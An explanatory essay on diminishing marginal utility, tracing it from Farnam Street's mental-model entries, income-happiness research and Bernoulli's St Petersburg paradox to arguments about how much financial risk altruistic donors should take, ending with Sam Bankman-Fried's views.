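# Diminishing marginal utility as a mental model, and what it implies for altruistic risk and AI-safety funding

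## What is diminishing marginal utility, and how does Farnam Street present it?

Diminishing marginal utility is the idea that each extra unit of a good is worth less to its holder than the unit before. A second winter coat, for example, is more useful than a fifth. Daniel Bernoulli applied the idea to gambling in the eighteenth century, and the marginalist economists of the nineteenth built a theory of prices on it. It now appears in economics courses, arguments about taxation and charity, and collections of general advice on thinking.

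*Utility* here is a number that represents how good an outcome is for someone. *Total utility* is the utility a person gets from all they have of a good, and *marginal utility* is what one more unit adds. Water is the usual example. In Econlib's *Human Flourishing and Marginal Utility*, the first glass relieves intense thirst, the second brings comfort, and the third gives only a modest pleasure. The numbers in this table are invented to show the pattern.

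| Glass | Marginal utility | Total utility | Average per glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2nd | 6 | 16 | 8 |
| 3rd | 3 | 19 | 6.3 |
| 4th | 1 | 20 | 5 |
| 5th | 0 | 20 | 4 |
| 6th | −2 | 18 | 3 |

Marginal utility falls from the second glass of water on, but the drinker's total utility keeps rising until the fourth. Total utility stops rising only when marginal utility reaches zero, and it falls only if another glass does harm. Saying that each glass is worth less than the last is therefore a much weaker claim than saying that more water no longer helps, because marginal utility can keep falling forever without reaching zero.

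Diminishing marginal utility matters most for money, where economists often assume *logarithmic utility*, meaning that utility rises by the same amount each time income or wealth doubles. Going from $20,000 a year to $40,000 then adds as much utility as going from $40,000 to $80,000, although the second step takes twice as many dollars. The utility of an income x is log(x), which rises without limit as income grows. The marginal utility of a dollar is proportional to 1/x, so a person with ten times the income gets a tenth as much utility from an extra dollar.

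### Farnam Street's old entry and its new one

Farnam Street is a blog by Shane Parrish, who also wrote the book series *The Great Mental Models*. Its best-known page is a catalogue of "mental models", which are simplified explanations of how something works that a reader can apply across fields. The idea comes from Charlie Munger, the investor who served as vice chairman of Berkshire Hathaway. In a speech in the 1990s, Munger argued that isolated facts are useless unless they hang together on a "latticework of theory", that the models in it must come from many disciplines, and that 80 or 90 of them would provide about 90% of what a person needs. He wanted many models because people with only one or two distort reality to fit them. Diminishing utility is easy to misuse this way because it fits so many things so well.

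An older version of the catalogue survives in a repost on Thrive Global, a site about well-being. Its microeconomics section includes a four-sentence entry headed "Utility (Marginal, Diminishing, Increasing)". The entry defines marginal utility as the value of one additional unit, which in most practical areas of life diminishes "at some point". In other cases, utility jumps up or down at a "critical point". In the entry's example, each further drink is worth less to a thirsty man, and enough water would eventually kill him.

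The entry is fairly careful for four sentences. Its heading includes the word "Increasing", and "at some point" allows for goods whose early units gain value before later ones lose it. The example of the thirsty man covers less than the definition, though. It shows the decline, and perhaps a sudden drop at the end, but nothing in the entry shows a sudden rise.

As of August 2026, the utility entry had no counterpart among the twelve economics entries in Farnam Street's *Mental Models* catalogue, which ran from scarcity to bubbles. The closest entry was "Law of Diminishing Returns", in the systems section. It uses the example of squeezing a lemon, where the first squeeze is easy but by the tenth you are struggling to get a few drops. Beginners likewise improve quickly and experts slowly, and the entry advises knowing when to stop optimising and move on to something else.

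The thirsty man illustrates diminishing utility, which concerns what a unit is worth to somebody, while the lemon illustrates diminishing returns, which concerns what an input produces. The Daily Omnivore's *Marginal Utility* (2014) gives the usual definition of diminishing returns: if a producer raises one input and holds all the others fixed, the extra output from each added unit falls. The tenth squeeze of the lemon yields less juice regardless of how much anyone enjoys it.

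Diminishing marginal utility and diminishing returns can each occur without the other. Villagers with a good spring can fill the hundredth bucket as easily as the first, even though they value each additional bucket less. A traveller at a failing well may need the third cup as desperately as the first but have to work three times as long to draw it. When both laws hold, their effects compound, because the value of another hour of work is the extra output multiplied by how much each unit is worth to whoever gets it.

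The old catalogue blurred the distinction between diminishing returns and diminishing utility. It also had a separate entry for each, but its example of diminishing returns was a poor family. The first sums of money lift the family out of poverty, but beyond some level more money "will not improve their lot", and too much could even destroy them. The example belongs under utility, because the family isn't producing anything and the entry is about what a dollar is worth to the people who receive it.

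### Does money stop helping?

The poor-family entry also contains the factual claim that the family's utility curve goes flat and may then turn down. This is a much stronger claim than diminishing utility, since a logarithmic curve has diminishing utility but never goes flat.

For some years the best-known evidence supported the family's view. In 2010 Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton analysed more than 450,000 responses to a daily Gallup survey of Americans and found that day-to-day happiness rose with income up to about $75,000 a year and then levelled off. Matthew Killingsworth contradicted this finding in 2021. He had prompted 33,391 employed American adults on their smartphones, typically three times a day for several weeks, to mark how they felt on a continuous scale from "very bad" to "very good". Average happiness in the 1.7 million replies rose linearly with the logarithm of income,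 well past $200,000.

Killingsworth and Kahneman then worked through the conflict together, with Barbara Mellers as facilitator. *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023) reanalysed the smartphone data, looking separately at the least happy, middling and happiest people at each income rather than averaging everyone. Among the least happy 15 to 20%, happiness rose until about $100,000 and then almost levelled off. In the middle it kept rising at much the same rate per doubling of income, and among the happiest it rose faster above $100,000 than below.

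They traced the 2010 plateau to the survey questions. Gallup had asked yes-or-no questions about whether people had felt happy, sad or worried for much of the previous day. The survey measured unhappiness well, but so many well-off people gave the best possible answers that it couldn't distinguish contented people from delighted ones.

Even the plateau among the unhappy may not be real. The $100,000 threshold was the 2010 study's figure adjusted for inflation, and Arslan (2024) objected in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated* that nobody had estimated it from the new data. The method also allowed for a jump in happiness at the threshold, and the jump among the unhappy was upward, which is inconsistent with money ceasing to matter there. When Arslan estimated the shape of the curve from the data, a bent line did not fit clearly better than a straight one. If there was any flattening,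 it came above $200,000, where there are few respondents. Bennedsen (2024), in *Income and emotional well-being*, argues more confidently for a plateau at around $200,000.

The evidence for a stopping point looks stronger in Europe. In *Machine learning in the prediction of human wellbeing*, Oparina, Kaiser and colleagues (2025) studied more than a million respondents in Germany, Britain and the United States, using algorithms that do not assume a particular curve. They measured life satisfaction, which is a judgement about one's life as a whole rather than one's present mood. Satisfaction followed the logarithmic pattern over much of the income range, then stopped rising at about £40,000 in Britain and €50,000 in Germany, adjusted for household size. They found no plateau in the American data, but the top income band there was "$100,000 or above", so the data could not have shown a plateau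 higher up.

Killingsworth has since studied that upper range by comparing the life satisfaction of some 33,000 American workers with that of two rich groups from earlier research, millionaires from several countries and members of the Forbes 400. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can Money Buy Happiness for Millionaires*, the low earners averaged just above 4 on a 7-point scale and the rich close to 6. The gap between the rich and middle earners was nearly three times the gap between middle and low earners. This is consistent with diminishing utility because it takes many more doublings to get from a middle income to a fortune than from a low income to a middle one.

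The 2023 slopes measure happiness per unit of *log* income, so they describe the effect of a proportional rise in income, such as a doubling, which is easy to confuse with the effect of an extra dollar. At the 30th percentile of happiness, the slope is nearly constant, at 1.33 below $100,000 and 1.21 above it. Dividing the slope by income gives the value of a dollar, and a dollar at $50,000 adds more than four times as much happiness as a dollar at $200,000. The two dollars would add the same amount only if the slope were four times as high at $200,000 as at $50,000. *Daniel Kahneman's Underappreciated Last Published Paper* (Capra and Kniesner, 2025) nevertheless concludes from the 2023 results that the marginal utility of income is no lower at high incomes than at low ones, and that the results therefore undercut one argument for favouring the poor when governments weigh costs and benefits.

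Killingsworth also interprets the findings per dollar. Knowledge at Wharton's *Why Income Inequality in America Is Hurting Collective Happiness* reports that a 10% raise brings the same predicted gain in happiness at any income, but that a sum spent on raises for people earning $40,000 does 100 times as much for happiness as the same sum spent on people earning $4 million. The per-dollar interpretation seems the better reading of the data.

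These curves mostly compare different people, not the same person before and after a raise, so they cannot establish that the money causes the difference. The association is also weak. In the smartphone data, the correlation between happiness and log income is 0.09, and the median person on $250,000 is only about five points happier, out of 100, than the median person on $15,000.

Well-being may also depend on income rank rather than absolute income. *Social status and the relationship between income rank and well-being* analyzed the two together across 109 nations and found that only rank predicted positive and negative feelings. If that is right, a raise helps partly by moving a person above others, and a curve fitted to individuals will overstate the gain when everyone gets richer at once.

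The old entry's claim that further dollars help less is therefore well supported. Further dollars may stop helping for some people and in some countries, at incomes far above any poor family's. These studies don't support the idea that they become harmful.

### When the next unit is worth more

The thirsty man fails to illustrate a "critical point", but the old catalogue has better examples elsewhere. Its "Criticality" entry describes water coming to the boil, where the last bit of heat turns the water to vapour after all the earlier heat had not. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare applies similar reasoning to products. A product that falls short of its rivals hardly sells, while one that is visibly better, by 10% say, can sell far more, so the improvement that takes it past the competition can be worth more than all the earlier improvements combined. Anyone who stopped halfway because progress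 had brought so little reward would miss that larger gain.

Networks depart from the pattern for a different reason. The old catalogue contrasts electricity, which greatly benefits even a single house, with the telephone, which becomes useful only as other houses get one too.

Goods that work only as a complete set are another exception. A car owner with no tyres gets no benefit from the first three, and the fourth adds all the value. Counting in sets partly removes the exception, because a second set of four is worth less than the first, but one has to work out the right unit for each good.

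A LessWrong discussion, *What resources have increasing marginal utility*, contains a plausible explanation of why diminishing marginal utility has the reputation of a law even though increasing marginal utility is so common. Learning to read makes all later learning easier, so the early stages of education become more valuable as they go. People can see this, so they continue until another year no longer adds more than the last one did. In general, someone whose next unit is worth more than the previous one has a good reason to keep going, so most people, most of the time, are already on the declining part of the curve. The argument assumes that they have the means to get that far, which someone who needs four tyres but can only buy three does not.

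In all these cases, the rule is to choose by what the next unit of each option would add, not by the average value of the units. The drinker in the table has had three glasses of water, worth an average of 6.3 each, and a fourth would add 1. If a first slice of bread is worth 5, the drinker should choose the bread, even though water has the higher average. Farnam Street's current advice about the lemon follows the same rule, with effort in place of water. The rule also applies to goods with thresholds, but the next step may then be more than one unit. A car owner who has two tyres should weigh the bread against two more tyres, since one more would add nothing.

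## Where did the idea come from, and why does it make people cautious about risk?

The rule of choosing by the next unit comes from nineteenth-century economists, but mathematicians had applied diminishing marginal utility to a gambling puzzle more than a century earlier. The Swiss mathematician Nicolas Bernoulli posed the puzzle in a 1713 letter to a French colleague, Pierre Rémond de Montmort. In the version that became standard, Peter tosses a coin until it lands heads. He pays Paul 1 ducat if heads comes on the first toss, 2 ducats on the second, 4 on the third, and so on, doubling the prize with each further toss. The puzzle is how much Paul's place in the game is worth.

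### The St Petersburg game

Mathematicians of the time answered such questions with *expected value*, the average of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Paul has a 1/2 chance of 1 ducat, which contributes half a ducat. He has a 1/4 chance of 2 ducats, which contributes another half, and so does every later toss:

½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 4 + … = ½ + ½ + ½ + … = ∞

By this standard, Paul should turn down any offer for his place in the game, however large. Yet any reasonable person would gladly sell it for 20 ducats, and a buyer who paid that price would lose money 31 times out of 32.

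Nicolas's cousin Daniel Bernoulli published an answer in 1738 in the journal of the St Petersburg academy, which gave the game its name. The paper, translated as *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (Bernoulli, 1954), begins with a simpler case. A very poor man gets a lottery ticket that is equally likely to pay 20,000 ducats or nothing. Its expected value is 10,000 ducats, but he would do well to sell it for 9,000, and a rich man would do well to buy it at that price. The ticket is the same for both men, so the difference must lie in what the money would do for each of them.

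Bernoulli assumed that the utility of a small gain is inversely proportional to the wealth a person already has. If wealth x grows by a small amount dx, utility grows by b·dx/x, where b is a constant. Adding up these gains from a starting wealth a gives b·log(x/a), which is logarithmic utility. He supported the assumption by comparing a man who has 100,000 ducats with a man who has 100,000 half-ducats, each living on the income from his fortune. A ducat is worth as much to the first man as a half-ducat is to the second, so a gain of one ducat gives the second man twice as much utility. This inference seems hasty, since both men buy bread at the same price. Bernoulli also allowed for exceptions, such as a rich prisoner who has 2,000 ducats and needs 2,000 more to buy his freedom. Like the car owner with two tyres, the prisoner is just short of a threshold.

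Suppose that Paul owns nothing but his place in the game. His expected utility, which averages the utilities of the prizes instead of the prizes themselves, is then

½ log 1 + ¼ log 2 + ⅛ log 4 + … = log 2 × (0/2 + 1/4 + 2/8 + 3/16 + …) = log 2

because the series in brackets adds up to 1. A certain 2 ducats also has a utility of log 2, so the game is worth exactly 2 ducats to him. By Bernoulli's figures it is worth about 3 ducats to someone who already has 10, about 4 to someone who has 100, and about 6 to someone who has 1,000. Only an enormous fortune would justify paying 20.

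Another Swiss mathematician, Gabriel Cramer, had proposed much the same idea ten years earlier, in a letter to Nicolas that Daniel quotes at the end of the paper. Cramer supposed that utility rises with the square root of money, so that 40 million ducats give twice the satisfaction of 10 million. The expected square root of the prize is about 1.71, and squaring that gives a price of about 2.9 ducats for the gamble.

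Cramer also tried a cruder solution. If no prize can exceed 2²⁴ ducats, or about 17 million, the expected value of the game is only 13 ducats, even without diminishing utility. Any real bank has such a limit, so the poor man's lottery ticket is better evidence for Bernoulli's theory than the game is. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, the philosopher Alan Hájek and the psychologist Michael Smithson reply that if Paul thinks there is any chance the bank can pay every prize, the expected value is infinite again.

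The Austrian mathematician Karl Menger gave a more damaging reply in 1934, using prizes that grow fast enough to offset the logarithm. If heads first comes on toss n, the player's wealth is multiplied by e^(2ⁿ), which is about 7 for the first toss, 55 for the second and 3,000 for the third. The logarithm of that factor is 2ⁿ and its probability is 1/2ⁿ, so each toss adds 1 to expected utility and the total is infinite. The same method works against any utility function that rises without limit, so Menger concluded that utility must have a ceiling.

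Peters (2011), in *Menger 1934 revisited*, argues that Menger's proof fails because it leaves out the price of the ticket. Under logarithmic utility, paying one's entire fortune is an infinite loss, which must be weighed against the infinite gain. Varma (2013), in *Time Resolution of the St. Petersburg Paradox*, removes the ticket and compares playing the game with receiving a guaranteed sum of any size. The player should still prefer the game, which is absurd, so Menger's conclusion appears to stand.

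### From a curve to caution

Bernoulli's method also applies to bets that people might actually face. Suppose a person with 100,000 and logarithmic utility faces an even chance of gaining or losing 50,000. The person's expected wealth is still 100,000. Bernoulli's rule for two equally likely outcomes is to multiply them and take the square root, so the bet is worth as much to this person as having √(50,000 × 150,000), or about 86,600, for certain. The person should therefore be willing to give up as much as about 13,400 to avoid the bet.

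This is because the two halves of the bet cover different stretches of the curve. Rising from 100,000 to 150,000 adds 0.41 to the logarithm of wealth, while falling to 50,000 subtracts 0.69. The money at risk is therefore worth more to this person than the money on offer, even if they don't dislike uncertainty itself. If the same person had 200,000, the bet would cost only about 6,400, because 50,000 would be a smaller part of their wealth and the curve is closer to straight over a short stretch.

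Bernoulli used the same reasoning to explain insurance. A St Petersburg merchant is waiting for goods that will sell for 10,000 rubles, but five of every hundred ships on the route sink. Insurance costs 800 rubles and the expected loss is 500, so on average the merchant loses money by insuring. He should still insure if his other wealth is below 5,043 rubles. An insurer with more than 14,243 rubles should be willing to sell him the policy, and both gain expected utility.

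Another merchant has 4,000 ducats at home and 8,000 ducats' worth of goods abroad, and one ship in ten sinks. The goods are worth 6,751 ducats to him if he sends them in one ship, and 7,033 if he divides them between two. Their expected value is 7,200 either way. Dividing the goods makes them worth more to him only because he is less likely to lose them all, which assumes that the ships sink independently.

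How much caution follows depends on how sharply the curve bends. Economists often use a family of curves with a single number for the curvature, η:

u(x) = x^(1−η) / (1−η)

Marginal utility is then x^(−η), so doubling a person's wealth divides the value of a further dollar by 2^η. At η = 0 the curve is a straight line, and Cramer's square root is the case η = ½. The formula divides by zero at η = 1, but subtracting the constant 1/(1−η) from it, which changes no decision, gives a curve that approaches log(x) as η approaches 1. The table shows the results of several values of η for the person with 100,000 who may gain or lose 50,000.

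| η | Value of a further dollar after wealth doubles | What the risky position is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% of its old value | 100,000 |
| ½ | 71% | 93,300 |
| 1 (logarithmic) | 50% | 86,600 |
| 2 | 25% | 75,000 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 67,100 |

When η is above 1, the curves also have the ceiling that Menger wanted. At η = 2, for instance, utility is −1/x, which approaches zero as wealth grows but never reaches it, so no monetary prizes can make the game's expected utility infinite.

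There may also be a reason for Bernoulli's kind of caution that doesn't depend on utility. Peters notes that people can reinvest what they win, so gains and losses multiply. Someone who stakes half their wealth on an even bet, wins once and loses once, goes from 100,000 to 150,000 and then to 75,000. Over many rounds, their wealth is typically multiplied by 0.866 per round, and logarithmic utility values a single such bet at the same fraction of starting wealth. Varma objects that one random number could settle an infinite series of coin tosses all at once, leaving no passage of time to average over. The growth argument seems a good reason for caution for people who repeatedly bet large fractions of their wealth, but a weaker one for someone who will bet only once.

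### The other route, through prices

For more than a century, economists took little notice of Bernoulli and developed the theory of prices without considering gambling. In 1854 Hermann Heinrich Gossen, a former Prussian civil servant, published a treatise containing what economists now call Gossen's two laws. The first is diminishing marginal utility. The second is that a person with several pleasures to choose from, and too little time for all of them, gets the most total enjoyment by dividing the time so that a further moment of any of them would add the same amount.

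Nobody paid attention to Gossen's book. According to HET Website's *Hermann Heinrich Gossen*, he ordered the remaining copies destroyed shortly before his death in 1858, and Robert Adamson, a Manchester philosopher, found a surviving copy in the British Museum twenty years later. By then William Stanley Jevons in England, Carl Menger (Karl's father) in Austria and Léon Walras in Switzerland had independently worked out the theory, between 1871 and 1874.

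Applied to money, Gossen's second law says to spend so that the last dollar on each good brings equal utility. Suppose a loaf of bread costs $1 and a piece of cheese $2, with these invented utilities:

| Unit | Utility of the loaf | Per dollar | Utility of the cheese | Per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 8 | 8 | 12 | 6 |
| 2nd | 6 | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| 3rd | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 4th | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

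A shopper with $7 does best with three loaves and two pieces of cheese. The last dollar spent on each then adds 4 units of utility. Trading the second piece of cheese, which costs $2, for two more $1 loaves would lose 8 units and gain at most 4. Trading two loaves for a third piece of cheese would lose 10 and gain 4. At the best split, the last piece of cheese adds twice as much utility as the last loaf because it costs twice as much.

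The equal-margin rule also explains why diamonds cost more than water, although people need water to live. Econlib describes Adam Smith as baffled by the question, while White (2003), in a thesis on Jevons, calls the paradox a "fable". Jevons gave the explanation textbooks still use in *The Theory of Political Economy*. A quart of water a day keeps a person alive, and several gallons are useful for cooking and washing, but most people hardly care about having more than that. Water therefore has immense total utility, but its marginal utility, on which the price a buyer will pay for another gallon depends, is close to zero. Diamonds are so scarce that even the last one sold goes to someone who wants it badly. In a drought the price of water would rise, and a traveller dying of thirst might trade a diamond for a flask of it.

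Carl Menger explained the same fact without units of utility. A household puts its first pail of water to the most important use and later pails to less important ones. If it loses a pail, it gives up only the least important of these uses, so that use sets the value of any one pail. This explanation requires ranking the uses, but not measuring how much more important drinking is than washing the floor.

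### Rankings, and a number recovered from gambles

Economists eventually decided that they did not need the measurement either. A person's purchases show which basket of goods they prefer, but not by how much, so an observer could replace all the utility numbers with others in the same order and predict the same purchases. In the earlier table, one to four glasses of water had total utilities of 10, 16, 19 and 20. Squaring these gives 100, 256, 361 and 400, which keeps the same order. But the second glass now adds 156 where the first added 100, so marginal utility rises before it falls. If only the order counts, whether marginal utility diminishes depends partly on which numbers one chooses.

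The equal-margin rule still holds after relabelling, because relabelling multiplies the marginal utilities of bread and cheese by the same factor, leaving their ratio unchanged. That ratio is the rate at which the shopper would willingly trade one for the other. By 1906, the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto had based much of consumer theory on rankings alone. Rankings were enough to explain purchases, but Bernoulli's theory averages utilities, and a ranking provides no quantities to average.

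The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern restored numerical utility in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944) by measuring it through choices among gambles. In their method, the worst outcome, say $0, has a utility of 0, and the best, say $100,000, has a utility of 1. To find the utility of $40,000, they look for the chance of winning $100,000, with nothing otherwise, that the person considers exactly as good as a certain $40,000. If that chance is 70%, the utility of $40,000 is 0.7.

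The theorem is that these numbers will predict all of a person's choices among gambles, provided the choices meet four conditions:

- The person can compare any two gambles.
- The preferences do not run in a circle.
- If the person prefers A to B, they also prefer a gamble that includes A to an otherwise identical gamble with B in its place.
- If A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

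Anyone who meets these conditions chooses as if to maximise expected utility. Only the zero and the size of the unit remain arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit, so the bend in the curve is meaningful again. Squaring the utilities, which was harmless before, would now turn the 0.7 for $40,000 into 0.49 and wrongly predict that the person prefers a 60% chance of $100,000 to a certain $40,000.

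This number is narrower than Bernoulli's idea, though, because it summarises choices and does not measure pleasure. Someone may want a 70% chance before risking $40,000 because the next $60,000 would do little for them, or because they hate gambling, and the number is 0.7 in either case. So the curve explains a person's caution only if there is independent evidence about what money does for them. The smartphone studies of happiness provide such evidence, but a curve of reported happiness may not have the same shape as a curve drawn from gambles.

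The numbers also can't be compared between people, because each person's zero and unit are arbitrary. So the theorem alone can't show that a dollar does more for a poor person than for a rich one. That conclusion needs a further assumption, such as that people with similar needs get similar benefits from similar incomes.

The conditions are also open to dispute. The fourth conflicts with Karl Menger's game, because if a gamble has infinite expected utility, even a one-in-a-billion chance of playing it, with ruin as the alternative, is better than any ordinary prize. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that this is why the standard axioms require a ceiling on utility.

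### Why refuse a small bet?

In 2000 the economist Matthew Rabin showed that a curve of utility over wealth cannot sensibly explain much of the caution people show. Suppose someone would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, however wealthy they were. Many people would find that natural. If the curve is the reason, the $110 above the person's current wealth must be worth less to them than the $100 below it. A dollar at the top of that $210 range is then worth at most 10/11 as much as a dollar at the bottom.

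The same must hold for the next $210, and the next. After a hundred such steps the person is only $21,000 richer, but a further dollar is worth less than a ten-thousandth of what it was. Extra money loses value so quickly that, by Rabin's calculation, this person would refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum, however large, which hardly anyone would do.

At ordinary rates, diminishing marginal utility produces almost no caution about bets this small. A person with logarithmic utility would refuse the $100 bet only if their entire wealth were below $1,100. Bernoulli had similarly remarked that plain expected value is close enough for games with insignificant stakes.

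Rabin suggested *loss aversion* as the explanation. This is the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had made central to their theory of risky choice. If losses count double, losing $100 weighs as much as gaining $200, so a gain of $110 isn't enough to compensate. People measure losses from what they have now, even as they get richer, so refusing the bet doesn't imply anything absurd about what a dollar would be worth to them if they had $21,000 more.

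James Cox and Vjollca Sadiraj defended expected utility against Rabin in 2006. Schechter (2006), in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*, summarises their reply as saying that the difficulty arises when utility depends on total wealth and disappears when it depends on income. This defence keeps the mathematics of expected utility but, like loss aversion, gives up Bernoulli's premise that a gain matters through what it adds to a person's fortune. On either account, someone's refusal to risk $100 is poor evidence of how quickly extra money loses value to them, and an estimate of η based on such refusals will be far too high.

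## Should people who give to help others be neutral about risk?

Bernoulli's merchant insures his cargo because he will have to live on whatever arrives. That reason for caution may be weaker when the money is for somebody else. Some members of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and arithmetic to work out how to help others as much as possible, have argued that donors should be *risk-neutral*, or nearly so. A risk-neutral donor ranks gambles by expected value alone, however widely the outcomes vary.

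Carl Shulman made the case for risk neutrality in *Salary or startup?*, published in January 2012 by 80,000 Hours, a charity that advises people on doing good through their work. Shulman, who then directed its careers research, considers a software engineer at Google tempted to leave and start a company. A tenth Ferrari would add little to the engineer's life, but a tenth vaccine would protect a tenth child. If the engineer means to give the money away, $1,000 for certain is therefore worth about as much as a one-in-ten chance of $10,000.

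This makes a large difference for startups. Shulman used figures from the economists Robert Hall and Susan Woodward on thousands of American companies that had raised venture capital. Two thirds of the companies left their founders with shares worth less than $1 million, but a few very large successes raised the average to $9.2 million per founding team. Hall and Woodward calculated that this gamble is worth $2 million to founders with logarithmic utility, and $0.9 million if the curvature η is 2. If Shulman is right, founders who would give the money away should value the gamble at close to the full $9.2 million.

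Tomasik (2013) applies the same reasoning to animals. Sparing ten of them from suffering is ten times as good as sparing one, even if the donor feels no better about it.

Shulman's argument holds only while the donations are small relative to the cause, because larger ones use up the best opportunities. Tomasik makes an exception for new charities with few backers. Whether such a charity gets going depends on its first donations, its first employees are probably its best, and it couldn't quickly use a windfall. So its backers should prefer a dependable sum to a gamble, unless there are so many of them that one or two will probably get rich anyway.

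Tomasik also guesses that $1 billion would do at most 300 to 500 times as much good as $1 million, since a donor would need to find hundreds of excellent charities or trust other people to choose them. On those figures, returns still diminish slowly enough that a 1 in 200 chance of $1 billion does more expected good than a certain $1 million.

### When donors share their luck

The economist Philip Trammell once defended bold investing by donors and has since argued against most of it. His subject is *financial* risk aversion, which means accepting a lower expected sum of money in return for a smaller chance of a large loss. He assumes that donors should maximise the expected good they do, and asks how they should invest to achieve that.

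A small donor may have reason to limit risk, even though her gift hardly changes a large cause's budget and her last dollar therefore does about as much good as her first. Trammell illustrates this with a billionaire who divides $1 billion of personal savings among 1,000 managers. Suppose the whole fortune should be 60% in shares and 40% in bonds, and 999 managers invest that way. The last manager shouldn't put everything into shares just because she manages only $1 million, since her shares will fall when everyone else's do.

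Donors to the same cause can be in the same position. Suppose 100 of them have one unit of money each, and the good the cause does equals the square root of its total funds. Each donor can take an even chance of tripling her money or losing it all.

| Who takes the bet | Funds afterwards | Expected good |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 | 10 |
| One donor | 102 or 99 | 10.02 |
| All 100, on one coin | 300 or 0 | 8.66 |
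| All 100, each on her own coin | close to 150 | about 12.2 |
| 50 donors, on one coin | 200 or 50 | 10.61 |

A donor who bets alone raises the expected good slightly, because the curve is almost straight between 99 and 102. If all 100 donors bet on the same coin flip, expected funds rise from 100 to 150, but expected good falls because half the time the cause has nothing left. If each donor bets on a separate flip, the wins and losses mostly cancel out. The donors are equally small in every row, so being small isn't enough to justify the bet.

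If all the bets depend on the same coin flip, the expected good is highest when 50 of the 100 donors bet. A donor who knows that the other 99 have bet should keep her money, because it will be all the cause has left if they lose. Keeping it raises the expected good from 8.66 to 9.13. Trammell similarly advises small donors to decide how much risk the cause's funds should carry in total, compare that with how much the funds carry now, and invest to narrow the gap.

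Donors gain and lose money together to the extent that they own the same investments. In a boom, other donors have more to give, governments have more to spend, and the people a charity serves may be better off too. Trammell gives the example of malaria in Kenya. Higher wages in Nairobi may raise the price of rural crops, so farming families eat better and are less likely to die if they catch the disease. An extra dollar spent on malaria then does a little less good than it would in a slump.

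Some evidence suggests that donations follow markets. Tomasik notes that gifts to Yale fell by 28% in 2008–09, while the market fell by 38%. The link between share prices and the lives of the poorest people is much less certain. Trammell knew of no good estimate, and a reviewer pointed him to studies that found no correlation, or even a negative one, between share returns and economic growth. A staff member at Open Philanthropy, as the foundation was then called, objected that subsistence farming, which supplies about half the calories in rural Africa, hardly follows the markets from year to year. The link may be stronger over decades, but the movement plans to spend most of its money sooner.

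### How fast do the good uses run out?

If donors do tend to gain and lose money at the same times, the right amount of risk depends on how quickly extra spending loses value as total spending on the cause grows, including what governments and the poor themselves spend. Trammell starts from ordinary households, whose utility curvature is typically estimated to be well above 1. A donor who supports a fixed group of identical poor families should be about as cautious as the families would be. One commenter replied that donors aren't limited to a fixed group and can reach more families when they have more money.

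Trammell accepts a version of this reply, which he considers the one solid argument for bolder investing. Donors who can switch causes can fund the most neglected one until a further dollar there does no more good than it would in the next, and then fund both. Suppose there are many equally important causes, ordered so that their existing funding rises steadily from zero. A donor tops up the least-funded ones to a common level x. This costs x²/2, the area of a triangle, so doubling the level takes four times the budget. If a further dollar to a cause with funding x is worth x^(−η), then a further dollar from a donor with budget B is worth (2B)^(−η/2).

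Switching between causes halves the curvature here. At η = 2, doubling the budget cuts the value of a further dollar to a quarter if the donor is the only funder of a single cause, but to a half if the donor can switch. Switching doesn't help if there is a fixed number of causes and all of them are equally well funded, because the donor then has to increase funding for them all at the same rate.

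Some of a startup's risk is private to the company, such as whether its product works, and some comes from the market as a whole. Founders can't easily sell most of their shares, because buyers would wonder what was wrong with the company, so a startup has to offer extra return to make up for the private risk. A donor among many can take that return and largely ignore the private risk, like the donors with separate coins. But startups also tend to rise and fall more than the market. Trammell concludes that small donors should be unusually willing to found companies, and that donors without companies should invest unusually safely to offset the startups' market risk. If startups swing twice as much as ordinary shares, a pool with 30% in startups and 70% in bonds has about as much market risk as a conventional pool with 60% in shares.

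Trammell is equally wary of counting on future donors. A young worker can take the risk of putting savings into shares because wages are fairly steady, and some effective altruists had compared the movement's future donations to those wages. Trammell thinks the donations are more like shares, because fashions in giving change and much of the money comes from technology founders. The commenter who had raised the objection about families replied that the movement's income had grown much faster than a typical wage, and that if the movement turned out to be a fad, its projects would probably have deserved less money anyway.

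Trammell guesses that donors in the movement should take only slightly more investment risk than people do for themselves. The commenter weighed the same considerations and favoured considerably more risk. The Open Philanthropy staff member shared Trammell's general caution, but doubted that the value of giving falls off faster than logarithmically. Trammell's point about correlation seems right, and the remaining disagreement is mostly about quantities that nobody has measured well.

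Some donors have hoped to avoid measuring the curve by using the *Kelly rule*, which John Kelly of Bell Labs published in 1956. The rule is to stake the fraction of one's wealth that maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, because over many bets this almost certainly leads to more money than staking any other fixed fraction. For the bet that triples or destroys the stake, the Kelly fraction is a quarter, while the best fraction under the square-root curve is a half. After 100 rounds, the Kelly bettor typically has 361 times her starting money, and someone who stakes half each time typically has what she started with.

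The economist Paul Samuelson objected repeatedly, including in a 1979 paper, that having more money almost every time is a different goal from maximising expected utility, because rare outcomes can outweigh the typical one. With the square-root curve, the person who stakes half has more than four times the expected utility of the Kelly bettor after those 100 rounds, because of a few extraordinary winning streaks. With a curve that flattens faster than the logarithm, the rare losing streaks matter more, and even the Kelly bettor stakes too much. The Kelly rule suits donors whose cause has logarithmic returns, so donors still need to know their cause's curve.

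### Bankman-Fried and FTX

Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and said he would give away nearly all his wealth, accepted the basic argument with unusually few qualifications. In an interview with 80,000 Hours (2022), he said donors might eventually run out of good uses for money, but probably not before they had spent at least $100 billion. He completely agreed when the interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that an altruist should be roughly risk-neutral, and that staking $10 billion on an even chance of $20 billion or nothing was "not so crazy". When he started FTX, he thought it had a 20% chance of any success, but he went ahead because the possible profits were so large.

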